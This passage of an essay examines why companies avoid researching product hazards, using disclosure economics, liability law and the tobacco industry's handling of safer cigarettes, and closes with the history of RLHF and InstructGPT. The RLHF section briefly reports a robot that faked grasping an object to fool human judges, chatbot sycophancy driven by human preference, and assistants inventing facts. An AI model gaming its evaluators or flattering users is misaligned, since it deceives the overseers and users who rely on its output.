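In the table, a company that buries a finding loses no sales. An economist might object that customers should grow suspicious of silence. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the classic version of this objection. Suppose a seller offers a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples, and the law forbids him to lie about the contents. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because with even three apples he would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should conclude there are exactly six. So he may as well tell the whole truth, even if he is the only seller and will never see these buyers again. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman facing a buyer of "extreme skepticism", who assumes that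 anything withheld is bad.

Cigarette makers profited from silence, so markets do not always work that way. Both arguments assume that the seller knows the quality of his product and that buyers know he knows it. Milgrom says the buyer in his model can, in effect, verify the claim "I have reported everything I know". He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts, in which case the seller reports the most favourable ones. Someone choosing between AI assistants based on long technical reports is probably closer to the second buyer.

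*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) drops the assumption that sellers know how harmful their products are. Each company in the model makes a different product and can pay to find out how harmful it is. Customers cannot tell whether a silent company is hiding a hazard or never looked for one.

Suppose there are 100 kettle makers whose kettles do $1, $2, $3, $4 or $5 of expected harm to a buyer, with 20 makers at each level. If every maker knows its level, buyers at first assume that a silent maker's kettles do the average harm, $3. The makers at $1 and $2 disclose their levels so that they can charge more. The average among the silent rises to $4, so the makers at $3 disclose too, then those at $4, until buyers can infer that any silent maker is at $5. Suppose instead that only half the makers at each level have tested their kettles. The 50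 untested makers' kettles still average $3. If the tested makers at $4 and $5 stay silent while the other tested makers disclose, the silent group averages about $3.43, so neither group has a reason to disclose. Buyers then expect about $3.43 of harm both from the worst kettles, which do $5, and from the untested ones, which average $3. The makers who never tested would like to prove that they don't know their level, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that no auditor could certify this.

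A company in this position loses nothing by studying its product's risk except the price of the research. It can publish good news and keep quiet about bad news, because buyers can't distinguish its silence from that of companies that never looked. A duty to disclose stops it from hiding bad news, so it gains less from research and does less of it. It still does some, because knowing the risk helps it set a better price. But Polinsky and Shavell calculate that when demand is linear (each dollar added to the price loses the same number of sales), the information is worth only half as much to the company as to society, so the company does too little research.

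Whether a duty to disclose helps therefore depends on two opposing effects. Customers learn everything companies know, but companies know less. Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better, and say they could not find a simple condition that determines which. When voluntary disclosure is better, it is because more companies look for hazards and some publish the good news they find, which is of limited help to anyone who wants the bad news.

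Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, had earlier favored requiring sellers to disclose, because sellers who may stay silent spend too much on acquiring information. The two conclusions differ at least partly because companies in the later model cannot collect the information's full value from customers. Shavell also distinguishes foreknowledge, which only tells a seller what the item is worth, from information that raises its value. A hazard finding resembles the first, and a fix with a large B resembles the second. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that a duty to disclose no longer gives the ideal result when owners already know more than buyers before they investigate. This assumption is probably more realistic, since companies that investigate a hazard usually suspect something already.

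None of the pressure that customers exert applies to hazards that fall on outsiders.

### Liability for knowing and liability for harm

In Polinsky and Shavell's main model, companies can hide bad news for free. The payoff model adds A, which makes the cigarette company worse off for having looked for a hazard. Wagner, a law professor, explains the basis for A in American law in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). People who sue over a slow-acting harm such as cancer must first produce research linking the product to their illness. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research but has the least reason to, because a manufacturer that does none can generally avoid liability, while one that finds a danger gives plaintiffs the evidence they need. Wagner concludes that it is "only rational for manufacturers to choose ignorance". She names tobacco and asbestos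 among her examples and reports that nobody had published toxicity research on more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce.

Her argument is weaker for harm that appears at once or has an unmistakable signature, because victims can then prove the cause without the company's help. In the payoff model, such harm has a larger H. An assistant that sends a customer's money to the wrong account leaves a record of what it did. Conversations in which an assistant gradually encourages someone's delusions are also recorded, but lawyers can argue for years about whether they caused the illness. So companies should have a stronger incentive to stay ignorant of the harm from flattery than of the harm from botched instructions, quite apart from what customers like.

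*Pure Smoke* (Givelber 2005) illustrates the same problem with a dark staircase. A guest falls, and the next day the owner installs a light. Courts generally will not let the guest use the new light to prove that the owner was careless, because owners might then leave their stairs dark. The rule's many exceptions make this protection uncertain. Even so, Givelber thinks people who know of a hazard with a feasible remedy will typically fix it, because otherwise they become liable for every future fall and may face punitive damages.

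This is a good objection to a general theory of chosen ignorance, and the payoff model supports it for hazards like the staircase. If the cigarette had a complete fix costing 1, with everything else unchanged, the company would look, fix the cigarette and lose 1 instead of 10. It would still keep quiet about the old cigarettes. The problem arises when there is no obvious fix and customers keep buying despite having heard about the danger. The company cannot be at fault for failing to make the product safer if nobody could have done so. Givelber argues that, considering liability alone, its rational course is not even to try.

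Lawmakers who want to encourage research should therefore care about which kind of liability they raise. In the earlier example of a hazard that falls on outsiders, the company looks and warns. If A rises from 4 to 10, so that the law punishes known hazards more severely, the value of warning falls to −6, and the company does best by never looking. If instead A stays at 4 and H rises from 1 to 8, so that the company pays for more of the harm whether or not it knew, never looking costs 8. Fixing the hazard and publishing the finding costs 5, so the company fixes and publishes.

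Under strict liability, a company pays for harm however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that disclosure rules then make no difference to customers, who expect compensation in any case, and that companies set prices to reflect whatever they learn. They add that if customers can reduce the harm themselves, for instance by taking a drug with meals, a strictly liable company wants to publish even bad news. But victims would still have to prove what caused their injuries, as Wagner points out, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

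### A penalty for not looking

A more direct remedy is to penalise companies for not looking. Let W be a penalty on a company that never looked and whose product turns out to be harmful. If research is free, the cigarette company starts looking once W exceeds 10, because not looking then costs more than the 20 it loses by looking and burying the result. The penalty can be smaller if it falls on every company that fails to look, whether or not its product is harmful. With an even chance that the hazard is real, it need only exceed 5 plus the cost of the research.

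The company now looks for hazards but still buries what it finds, so the public doesn't see the results. A duty to test therefore needs a duty to disclose, which requires larger penalties. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the fine for concealment would have to exceed 500 before the cigarette company preferred to publish. Looking would then cost it 145, and W, the penalty for not looking, would have to exceed 135 before it looked at all. A fine of 100 for concealment would be counterproductive by itself. Burying would still be the company's best choice once it knew of the hazard, at −45, and the penalty needed to make it look would rise from 10 to 35.

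Some theory suggests that penalties for hiding information can backfire. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes damages if he is caught hiding an estimate of an asset's value. Raising the damages, or the chance of catching him, makes him disclose less often. One possible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing. This is less likely to matter for cancer, because no payment can fully compensate the buyer.

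Polinsky and Shavell point out that if a government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, it should also require them to disclose everything, because disclosure rules would no longer discourage research. In practice, governments control research only crudely. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for anyone heavier. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test whether the smoke is poisonous. A company will run a required test, but may learn nothing from it about related hazards.

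Wagner distinguishes ignorance that a reasonable amount of research would cure from ignorance that no experiment can cure. She notes that a laboratory would need to feed and observe about six million rodents to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. A penalty is fair only if reasonable research would have cured the ignorance, so somebody has to judge each case.

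Legal scholars have proposed real versions of W. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* argues that courts should treat a failure to test chemicals as a public nuisance, so that nobody has to show an injury first. Wagner (2004) objects to laws that don't require assessment and then impose extra regulation on companies that do assess. She adds that when the stakes are high, companies also spend money on discrediting public research. Wagner (2024), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, describes companies that hold off lawsuits by controlling the science the lawsuits would need. The payoff model leaves out the option of discrediting other people's research, which would lower H and make never looking even more attractive.

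### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out conscience, which some employees of real companies have. Askell and colleagues treat AI companies as driven by profit to examine a worst case. They do not find this assumption plausible, and they say that motives other than profit will nearly always favour caution. They also warn that treating companies as driven by profit can make them so. Staff can change the payoffs by resigning or leaking. Suppose resignations over burying the flattery finding would cost the company an extra 16. A silent fix, at −35, would then be better for the company than burying the finding, at −36. But never looking would still cost only 10, so employees who hate concealment also give their managers another reason not to look for the hazard, unless the employees insist on looking too.

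The model also leaves out competition over time. The loss of 30 from removing flattery assumes that users can switch to a rival that still flatters them. If every developer removed it at once, the loss might be only 3. A silent fix would then cost 8, less than the 10 from never looking, and each company would find research worthwhile. Competition can also make research less worthwhile when a company is racing to release a product. The model also omits what outsiders can find. Anyone with a subscription can test a chatbot, which makes an AI developer's secrets harder to keep than those of a cigarette maker with its own laboratory.

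The most misleading simplification may be that the company knows B before it looks. Usually it does not know whether it will find a fault that customers will pay to have fixed or one that they enjoy. Suppose that it might find either the assistant's hazard, which is worth 52 more than not looking, or flattery, which is worth 10 less than not looking. Leaving aside the cost of research, looking pays if the chance of finding the assistant's hazard is above 10 in 62, or about 16%. The hope of finding a profitable fix may be one reason why the cigarette makers studied smoking when, by the table's figures, they should not have. A developer with a one-in-five chance of finding a profitable fix therefore has a reason to investigate everything and then bury the four findings in five that would lose it money.

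## Why cigarette makers did not sell a safer cigarette

Cigarette makers looked for a profitable fix, and some of their scientists thought they had found one. In 1977 Benito Vila of Lorillard, an American cigarette company, wrote to a marketing executive that every smoker he knew of had at some time wished to be a non-smoker. If Lorillard could find another acceptable way to deliver nicotine, he was "100% sure we would have a gigantic brand". His letter appears in the US Department of Justice's *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact* (2003). Government lawyers wrote that document to argue their side of a racketeering case against the industry, but they quote the companies' own papers at length.

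If Vila was right, smokers would have paid for a safer product, and the payoff model's assumption that they would not is too pessimistic. In that case, either nobody knew how to make a safer product that smokers would accept, or the companies had reasons not to sell one.

### What burning tobacco does

Nicotine keeps people smoking, but it does not cause most of the deaths. Burning tobacco produces tar, a sticky mixture that includes many cancer-causing substances, and carbon monoxide, which strains the heart. Tobacco also releases nicotine when it is heated without burning. The worst of the hazard is therefore unavoidable in a burning cigarette, but it may be possible to supply the nicotine smokers pay for without burning tobacco.

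Scientists at R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel, reached much the same conclusion. Givelber, whose study draws on the companies' internal files, cites a 1991 summary in which Reynolds acknowledged that burning tobacco causes "biological activity", the industry's euphemism for cancer-causing effects. In other papers, Reynolds acknowledged that only a product that did not burn tobacco would eliminate this activity.

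A manufacturer that still sold cigarettes that had to be lit could change the tobacco, alter the way it burned or filter the smoke. Each of these can reduce the amount of poison that a laboratory machine collects, but finding out whether fewer smokers will die is much harder, because lung cancer usually takes decades to appear. In 2001 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, warned that a product could reduce each smoker's exposure and still fail to reduce harm overall if it led more people to start smoking or fewer to quit.

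Cigarette companies benefited from the belief that nobody could make a safer cigarette. In the 1960s the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, accepted this belief as fact and exempted cigarettes from a new rule on defective products. When a company said the hazard was inherent, it was describing the chemistry and also defending itself against lawsuits. A safer cigarette would have weakened that defence for every brand.

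### Liggett's palladium cigarette

In the 1950s the cancer researcher Ernest Wynder painted tar from cigarette smoke on the backs of mice, and tumours grew. The cigarette companies insisted in public that experiments like this proved nothing about people. But Liggett & Myers, the smallest of the major American companies, went looking for a cigarette whose tar would not produce the tumours. One of its leading researchers dated the work from 1955. SourceWatch's *Liggett* dates the project that came closest, which Liggett called XA, from 1968. (SourceWatch is an online encyclopedia whose tobacco pages an anti-smoking foundation paid for.)

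Liggett's scientists treated the tobacco with palladium, a metal used in catalytic converters, and with a nitrate. SourceWatch's *Project XA* explains that the palladium acted as a catalyst, making the tobacco burn more completely so that more of the dangerous by-products burned up before they reached the smoker.

The scientists then repeated the mouse test with tar from the new cigarette, and according to Givelber it caused significantly less tumour growth. James Mold, the assistant director of research, testified years later that the cigarette "eliminated carcinogenic activity" and that consumer tests had shown it to be commercially acceptable. His scientific claim is too strong, because results from mouse skin may not apply to human lungs, and a test for skin tumours cannot detect heart disease or emphysema. Still, by 1979 Liggett had spent about $14 million, internally declared the project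 a success and started to stockpile palladium, but it never put the cigarette on sale.

Mold gave the best-known account of why. After 1975, he said, lawyers attended every meeting on the project and collected everybody's notes at the end. They had all documents sent to the legal department so that the company could claim attorney-client privilege and keep them out of court. He said the lawyers used every problem with the project to try to kill it. Mold acknowledged that he had no part in the decision, but he thought the managers who made it feared that the new cigarette would "seriously indict them" for having sold the old ones. He also remembered Liggett's president saying that someone at Philip Morris had threatened to "clobber" the company if it tried to sell XA.

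The story of the threat is third-hand, because Mold was recalling his president's account of what an unnamed person had said. The government's lawyers instead blamed Brown & Williamson, another competitor. According to SourceWatch, they said it had threatened Liggett's "very existence" and threatened to shut Liggett out of the companies' joint legal defence and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body. Both companies may have threatened Liggett, but the details are unreliable. Losing the joint defence would have hurt a small company. Liggett's owner testified in 1997 that Philip Morris had begun paying Liggett's legal fees under an agreement made in December 1995, the Los Angeles Times (1997) reported.

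The evidence is better for Mold's other reason, the fear of what selling a safer cigarette would imply about other cigarettes. A Liggett executive, quoted by SourceWatch, warned in writing that "any domestic activity" would make cancer lawsuits over the company's existing brands more likely. The word "domestic" suggests that the main worry was American courts. Meyer, formerly Liggett's outside counsel, testified in 1998 for the state of Washington in its lawsuit against the industry. In a newspaper story reposted as Media Awareness Project's *Ex-Tobacco Lawyer Testifies For State About Research*, he says the industry's lawyers thought a "safe" cigarette would amount to admitting that all the others were dangerous, and would bring on endless lawsuits. Unlike Mold, Meyer had not spent years on a cancelled project. But by then Liggett had settled with several states and waived its legal privilege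 so that he could testify, and it looked better as a company the others had bullied than as one that had lost its nerve.

The industry also had an innocent explanation for not using palladium. Reynolds had tried putting the metal in a filter, and said it stopped partly because commercial use would exhaust the world's supply within a year. Mold said supply would have been no problem. Lawyers at Jones Day, the firm advising Reynolds, noted privately that carmakers' use of palladium seemed to support Mold, and that someone would have to resolve the contradiction. The two accounts may not conflict much, because Reynolds sold far more cigarettes than Liggett and would have needed far more palladium.

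In its racketeering case, the government charged the tobacco companies with suppressing safer cigarettes. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the companies on most of the other charges in 2006, but she found that the government had failed to prove they deliberately chose not to market less hazardous cigarettes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. Mold could still be right about Liggett, since a charge can be true without being proved. But Kessler heard far more evidence than most people who retell the XA story, and she was not inclined to give the companies the benefit of the doubt. It seems fair to conclude that fear of an admission weighed heavily on Liggett's managers, and that nobody has proved an industry-wide plot to keep safer cigarettes off the market.

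### What the lawyers did to research

The lawyers' influence over research is much easier to document than their reasons for killing XA. At a conference American Tobacco held at its new laboratory in 1966, one of its lawyers, a Miss Brown, explained why the company should leave health research to others. She said that if it painted tar on mice, a jury would take this as an admission that Wynder's experiments were meaningful. She also warned that juries would compare whatever research the company did with the scale of cancer and heart disease, and call it paltry. But she said the choice of experiments was up to the company.

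Reynolds ran an animal laboratory, known as the "mouse house", from 1965 until 1970, when it closed the laboratory and laid off the scientists. One of them said the company did not want to collect information that might damage it, and added, "Ignorance is bliss." Company officials said the industry's research council could do the work more efficiently. In 1985 a toxicologist hired by Reynolds's lawyers reviewed the laboratory's work and blamed the closure on bad management and overspending. He was hardly independent, but laboratories do close for such reasons, and the laid-off scientist had as much reason to be biased.

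Reynolds's lawyers also told the marketing staff what they could write down. In 1980 one of them, Samuel Witt, told the staff that they could not offer worried smokers a solution because of "two words: product liability". He asked whether their files held any strategy documents proposing the development of a safer cigarette, and answered with a firm no himself. Givelber reads this as a polite instruction to get rid of any such documents. Reynolds was starting to develop a safer cigarette at the time.

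The most striking allegations concern Brown & Williamson, a subsidiary of British American Tobacco (BAT). In 1989 BAT's research chiefs met in Vancouver and discussed, among other things, how to remove selected poisons from smoke. The US Department of Justice says company lawyers cut twelve of the fourteen pages of minutes, including everything that implied existing cigarettes were unsafe. Afterwards Brown & Williamson's president told Jeffrey Wigand, its head of research, to drop the subject. That October an in-house lawyer, Kendrick Wells, argued against showing regulators a modified cigarette. He reasoned that science had not established that smoking caused disease, so no cigarette could be safer than another.

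Liability can't have been the whole explanation. Givelber points out that British courts make the loser pay the winner's costs, so British companies had much less to fear from smokers' lawsuits, yet BAT also denied the link to disease. But in 1980 somebody at BAT blamed the company's lack of credibility on "the severe constraint of the American legal position", in a secret paper proposing that BAT admit that smoking probably harmed a small percentage of heavy smokers. Within months Reynolds's chief scientist, Frank Colby, was trying to talk BAT's research director out of the idea, and BAT seems to have kept denying the link.

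Colby had reason to interfere, because an admission by BAT in London would have helped people suing Reynolds in America. Askell and colleagues expect shared losses like these to make companies cooperate on safety, but they gave the cigarette makers a reason to stay silent together. If Mold or the government's lawyers were right about the threats to Liggett, the cigarette makers also had a reason to punish a competitor for having a safer product, because it could expose them to the same losses.

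### Cigarettes that heat tobacco instead of burning it

The companies also tried to deliver nicotine without burning anything. After the British health ministry declared in February 1954 that smoking was linked to lung cancer, Charles Ellis, BAT's scientific adviser, pressed for a device that could do this. The Battelle research institute in Geneva proposed one, called Ariel, in 1962, and wrote that it should be about as addictive as a cigarette. Ellis smoked two crude versions and reported a marked effect from the nicotine.

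On 18 February 1963 a Battelle scientist told Ellis that a satisfactory device looked very likely. On the same day D. R. Clarke, a member of BAT's board, wrote that Ariel had no future unless somebody proved that the ordinary cigarette was harmful and the industry could not remove the cause. Ariel was valuable only if ordinary cigarettes were harmful, which the company was publicly denying. Ellis became less enthusiastic about the project, and that November he asked for the draft patent to describe some components of ordinary smoke as undesirable "in some people's opinion" instead of "not beneficial".

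In 1966 S. J. Green, the BAT scientist who later condemned demands for scientific proof, asked the company to hold up further work on Ariel. An internal report had called the project's objective achievable but the existing devices "still a considerable way from being acceptable and easily produced". The US Department of Justice treats the episode as suppression, but an unfinished device is a good reason to stop work. BAT's handling of the patents is better evidence of suppression. It had registered them under Battelle's name "for security reasons", according to a letter in its files. When another company asked for a licence in 1970, Green thought a refusal would be embarrassing if it became public, because people could say BAT was blocking an alternative to cigarettes.

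In 1981 the chief executive of Reynolds, Gerald Long, proposed a product that would look and taste like a cigarette without the health worries. He expected it to appeal to smokers and also to people who had quit, which is a large drawback for public health. Reynolds launched the product, called Premier, in 1988. The smoker lit a heating element, and the hot smoke passed through the tobacco and picked up nicotine. The smoke was mostly water and glycerol.

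Reynolds could not tell customers why they should want its Premier cigarette. J. F. Dorsey, a Reynolds lawyer, warned the sales staff that customers would push them to call Premier safe and that they must resist. The approved word was "cleaner". According to SourceWatch, Reynolds told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it would make no health claims, because promoting one cigarette as safer would be "an indictment of the tobacco industry". One employee asked in an anonymous note whether the staff needed to work so hard to make Premier safe if the company would not market it as safe.

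Premier failed almost at once. By February 1989 shipments were 95% below the original projections, and Reynolds withdrew it at the end of that month. Smokers disliked the taste and found the cigarette hard to draw on. The American Medical Association had also led a campaign to have the FDA regulate it as a drug. Reynolds had given smokers no reason to put up with an unpleasant cigarette, so the failure does not show how Premier would have sold with an honest explanation. It probably would still have sold poorly, because when Reynolds asked consumers about an earlier smokeless device around 1970, they liked neither the taste nor the idea.

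Reynolds did make a health claim for a later version, Eclipse, this time advertising that it "may present less risk of cancer, chronic bronchitis, and possibly emphysema" than other cigarettes. Tobacco Control Laws' *State of Vermont v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co* describes the studies behind the claim as short, small and funded by the industry. In March 2005 the attorneys general of 40 states told Reynolds that the claim broke the law, but the company kept making it for about two more years. Vermont sued. The Chittenden Superior Court's *State of Vermont v. R. J. Reynolds Tobacco Co* (2010) records an interim decision on liability, and in 2013 the court fined Reynolds more than $8.3 million for over 6,776 deceptive statements, or roughly $1,200 each.

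The court also barred Reynolds from making such claims in Vermont without either a long-term study of smokers who used the product or several studies showing fewer early signs of disease, using measures that experts broadly accept. This is a sensible rule, but it meant that a company with a truly safer cigarette could not advertise it as safer until people had smoked it for years or scientists had agreed on which early signs to measure. An AI developer that improves how well its assistant follows instructions can show customers the difference the same day.

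### Filters and "light" cigarettes

The only cigarettes that sold on a promise of safety, filtered and low-tar ones, were no safer. According to the US Department of Justice, companies advertised them as less harmful before the mid-1950s. After that, companies mostly implied this with words such as "light" and "mild". BAT's staff distinguished "health-image cigarettes" from "health-oriented" ones, which might actually cause less disease.

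Light cigarettes did not make smoking safer because smokers changed how they smoked. A testing machine takes the same puffs from every brand, so it may measure half as much tar and nicotine from a light cigarette as from a regular one. But an addicted smoker wants the usual amount of nicotine and gets it by inhaling more deeply, taking more puffs or smoking more cigarettes. A smoker who takes in twice as much smoke to get the usual nicotine also gets the usual tar. The National Cancer Institute, the American government's cancer research agency, has concluded that light cigarettes do not reduce the health risks of smoking.

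Some people outside the industry made the same mistake. Gio Gori, who ran a government programme at the institute from 1969 to 1977 to develop less hazardous cigarettes, thought people might be able to smoke a limited number of sufficiently weak ones at a tolerable risk. He later recognised that smokers did not smoke them in a less hazardous way. But the companies had better information. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Judge Kessler's Findings* lists her conclusions that the companies knew smokers chose light brands for a supposed health benefit and used them as an excuse not to quit. She also found that the companies knew smokers made up for almost all of the missing nicotine, but publicly denied it. The Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette makers lose their appeal of landmark ruling* reports that she ordered the companies to stop using "light", "mild", "low tar" and similar words. An appeals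 court largely upheld her ruling.

The government also contended that this marketing increased sales, which is plausible because smokers were choosing the brands for their health. If so, customers were willing to pay for safety but could not tell whether they were getting it, because a smoker cannot feel a lower risk of cancer. Liggett had to spend about $14 million to reduce tumours in mice, while a competitor could satisfy the same customer with a filter and a pale packet. In Grossman's market for apples, the law stops the seller from lying, but for decades nobody enforced such a law on cigarette makers.

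Light cigarettes also make it harder to condemn the lawyers. By forbidding the companies to call any cigarette safer, the lawyers prevented many false claims and perhaps a few true ones. Givelber guesses that on balance this helped public health, because an express promise would have persuaded more people to keep smoking. His guess holds only if there were few true claims to suppress. If XA would have saved many lives, the lawyers' caution did far more harm, but nobody tested XA on enough people to know.

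### After the companies admitted that smoking kills

Liggett was the first cigarette maker to admit that smoking causes disease. Its owner, Bennett LeBow, had denied this under oath in 1993. According to FAMRI's *Brion Trial*, he told jurors at a Florida trial in July 1997 that smoking causes cancer, heart disease and emphysema. By 2005 Philip Morris and Brown & Williamson said on their websites that smoking causes disease, while Reynolds said that it "may contribute" to causing disease in some people. The companies gave a fuller account only after Kessler ordered them to publish corrective statements, which finally ran in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

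If fear of making an admission was all that had kept the palladium cigarette from succeeding, it should have done well once LeBow, Liggett's owner, had made that admission. His group launched a palladium cigarette called Omni and advertised it with the words "Reduced Carcinogens. Premium Taste." In 2005 Givelber wrote that the safer cigarettes then on the market had not won broad acceptance, either because they lacked taste or because smokers did not know about the supposed benefits.

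Omni's fate suggests that XA would have been a modest product in 1979 rather than Vila's gigantic brand, but the comparison is imperfect. Liggett's group was small, and it accused Philip Morris and BAT of lobbying officials in Argentina to ban a genetically modified tobacco that the group needed. An Argentine provincial minister confirmed that the two companies had warned him that his province could lose business. By the time Omni went on sale, smokers had also spent decades hearing that one brand or another was gentler.

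Smoke-free products have done much better. Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, reported that they brought in a little over 40% of its net revenue in 2025. They include IQOS, which heats tobacco electronically, as well as nicotine pouches and e-cigarettes. The company now says that cigarettes are harmful and uses this to sell the alternatives. It can be frank partly because it separated in 2008 from the American business that faces most of the lawsuits. It still sells cigarettes, which bring in more than half of its revenue.

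A 2022 review by Cochrane, an independent international network that assesses medical evidence, found moderately certain evidence that people who switched to heated tobacco took in fewer toxic substances than people who kept smoking. Tobacco companies had funded all eleven safety trials, and no trial had measured whether the products helped people quit. In 2020 the FDA let Philip Morris advertise that switching completely to IQOS reduces exposure to harmful chemicals, but not that it lowers the risk of disease. Only years of use can show whether lower exposure leads to less disease, and Reynolds had the same problem in Vermont.

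Admitting the hazard has not removed the legal risk either. CVN's *Amaral v. Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds* (2025) records that in March 2025 a jury awarded $40.58 million to the estate of a smoker who had died of lung cancer. The estate's lawyers had argued, among other things, that the companies could have made their cigarettes safer and non-addictive. The companies replied that their cigarettes were not defectively designed and that the smoker had known the danger. Dorsey had warned Reynolds's sales staff of a similar argument in 1988, telling them that plaintiffs' lawyers hoped to prove the company could have sold Premier many years earlier.

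### The product and the admission

Since the companies faced both obstacles for decades, it is hard to say how much each one mattered. Their response to house fires offers some evidence. It was common knowledge that cigarettes start house fires, and a cigarette that goes out by itself when dropped would start fewer. Making one seemed feasible without taking away the nicotine or the flame. Yet according to a BAT document from 1983, the Tobacco Institute decided not to work on such cigarettes "for product liability reasons". The companies worried about being blamed for earlier fires. Money may also have mattered, since Reynolds estimated in 1988 that the change would require $200 million to $300 million of new facilities.

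The admission problem best explains the companies' private conduct, including the lawyers at Liggett's meetings, the care over Ariel's patent and the pressure on BAT in 1980. The difficulty of making a safer cigarette cannot explain this conduct, because a company with a hopeless research project has no need to hide the minutes of its meetings. But the products themselves explain most of the poor sales. Smokers rejected Premier largely for its taste, and neither Eclipse nor Omni caught on even when the companies made health claims.

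AI products are easier to fix than cigarettes, at least when customers notice the fault, such as an invented refund policy. But customers have to take the seller's word that a product is less likely to help someone make a weapon, just as smokers had to take the seller's word that a cigarette was less likely to cause cancer. For such hazards, AI has less of an advantage over tobacco, and a developer could profit as much from appearing safe as cigarette makers did from filters.

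The problem of admitting that a product is dangerous has little to do with tobacco itself. It grows with the number of people the product has already hurt, so a company that fears it has a reason to admit a hazard early. If the cigarette makers had admitted the danger in 1954, they would have had to answer to one generation of smokers, but by 1997, when LeBow admitted it, there were two more.

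## How far training on human feedback made AI assistants sellable

Reynolds worked for years on its Premier cigarette, but smokers disliked it. In 2022, OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to try to make a language model less likely to ignore instructions and invent facts, and the people who tested the result preferred it by a wide margin. RLHF began largely as safety research and is the usual example of such research that also sells. It is less clear whether developers could have sold assistants about as well without it. Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka gave very different answers shortly after ChatGPT came out.

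### Where the method came from

In reinforcement learning, a program tries things out and receives a numerical reward when it does well. Somebody has to specify what earns the reward, which is hard for most jobs that people care about. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot learning to scramble eggs, where a simple formula based on the robot's sensors will often reward behaviour that nobody wants. They said this difficulty underlay recent concerns about AI systems whose objectives do not match human values.

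They solved this by having people judge the behaviour instead of describing it. A person watched two clips of the program at work, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better. The researchers used these judgements to train a *reward model*, a second program that predicts which clip people will prefer, and trained the first program to earn high scores from it. People kept judging new clips during training, so the reward model kept improving.

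The reward model scores each clip, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted preference. If one clip scores 3 and the other scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 88%. If people keep choosing the other clip, training moves the scores closer together and eventually reverses their order. Chess ratings predict game results in much the same way.

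According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements, which took a person less than an hour. A reward that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a clumsier flip. But a robot trained this way to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture that helped people judge depth. Sycophancy in chatbots has a similar cause, since people sometimes prefer an answer because it flatters them.

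There is good evidence that safety was a motive. OpenAI credited its safety team and called the work a step towards safe AI, and DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* presented it as the first result of a collaboration on technical AI safety. Companies often make such claims, but Christiano had been writing about the idea since 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate what it did. He expected this to run into serious trouble, because people cannot always judge the consequences of an action and a capable system might behave well until it was too late to stop it. Most researchers he talked to weren't interested in these problems, because they thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. He wanted to show that it was practical so that people would start working on the problems it could not fix.

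### What OpenAI did to GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could write fluently but often failed to do what people asked, because OpenAI had trained it to continue text from the internet. When researchers asked it what a list in a piece of code was for, it sometimes replied with four multiple-choice options and no answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers hired about 40 contractors to help correct this and called the corrected models InstructGPT.

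The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, a step known as *supervised fine-tuning*. The training set had about 13,000 prompts, some written by the contractors and others sent in by OpenAI's customers. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several answers. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since putting nine answers in order produces 36 pairwise comparisons. The team trained a reward model on these comparisons, using essentially the 2017 formula with written answers in place of clips.

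Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to push the model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. A model trained this way may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, much as the robot hand exploited the camera, so the team penalised it for straying too far from the version trained on demonstrations. For each answer it received

r − β ln(p/p₀),

where r is the reward model's score, p is the probability that the new model gives that answer, p₀ is the probability that the earlier version would have given it, and β sets the size of the penalty. If the new model is ten times as likely to give an answer, and β is 0.5 (an invented value), the penalty is about 1.15. The answer has to score roughly that much better than usual for the change to be worthwhile.

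The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when the team gave GPT-3 a carefully written prompt with examples. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The graders had supplied the training data, so they might have preferred InstructGPT only because it had learned their tastes. However, other contractors who had produced no training data preferred it at about the same rate. The test prompts also came from customers who had been using earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results hardly changed with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

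The results on safety were more mixed. When a task required the model to use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat popular misconceptions, Ouyang and colleagues say in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, though they later call the improvements "small but significant". InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when instructed to be respectful, but had no advantage without that instruction. When instructed to give toxic answers, it was much more toxic than GPT-3.

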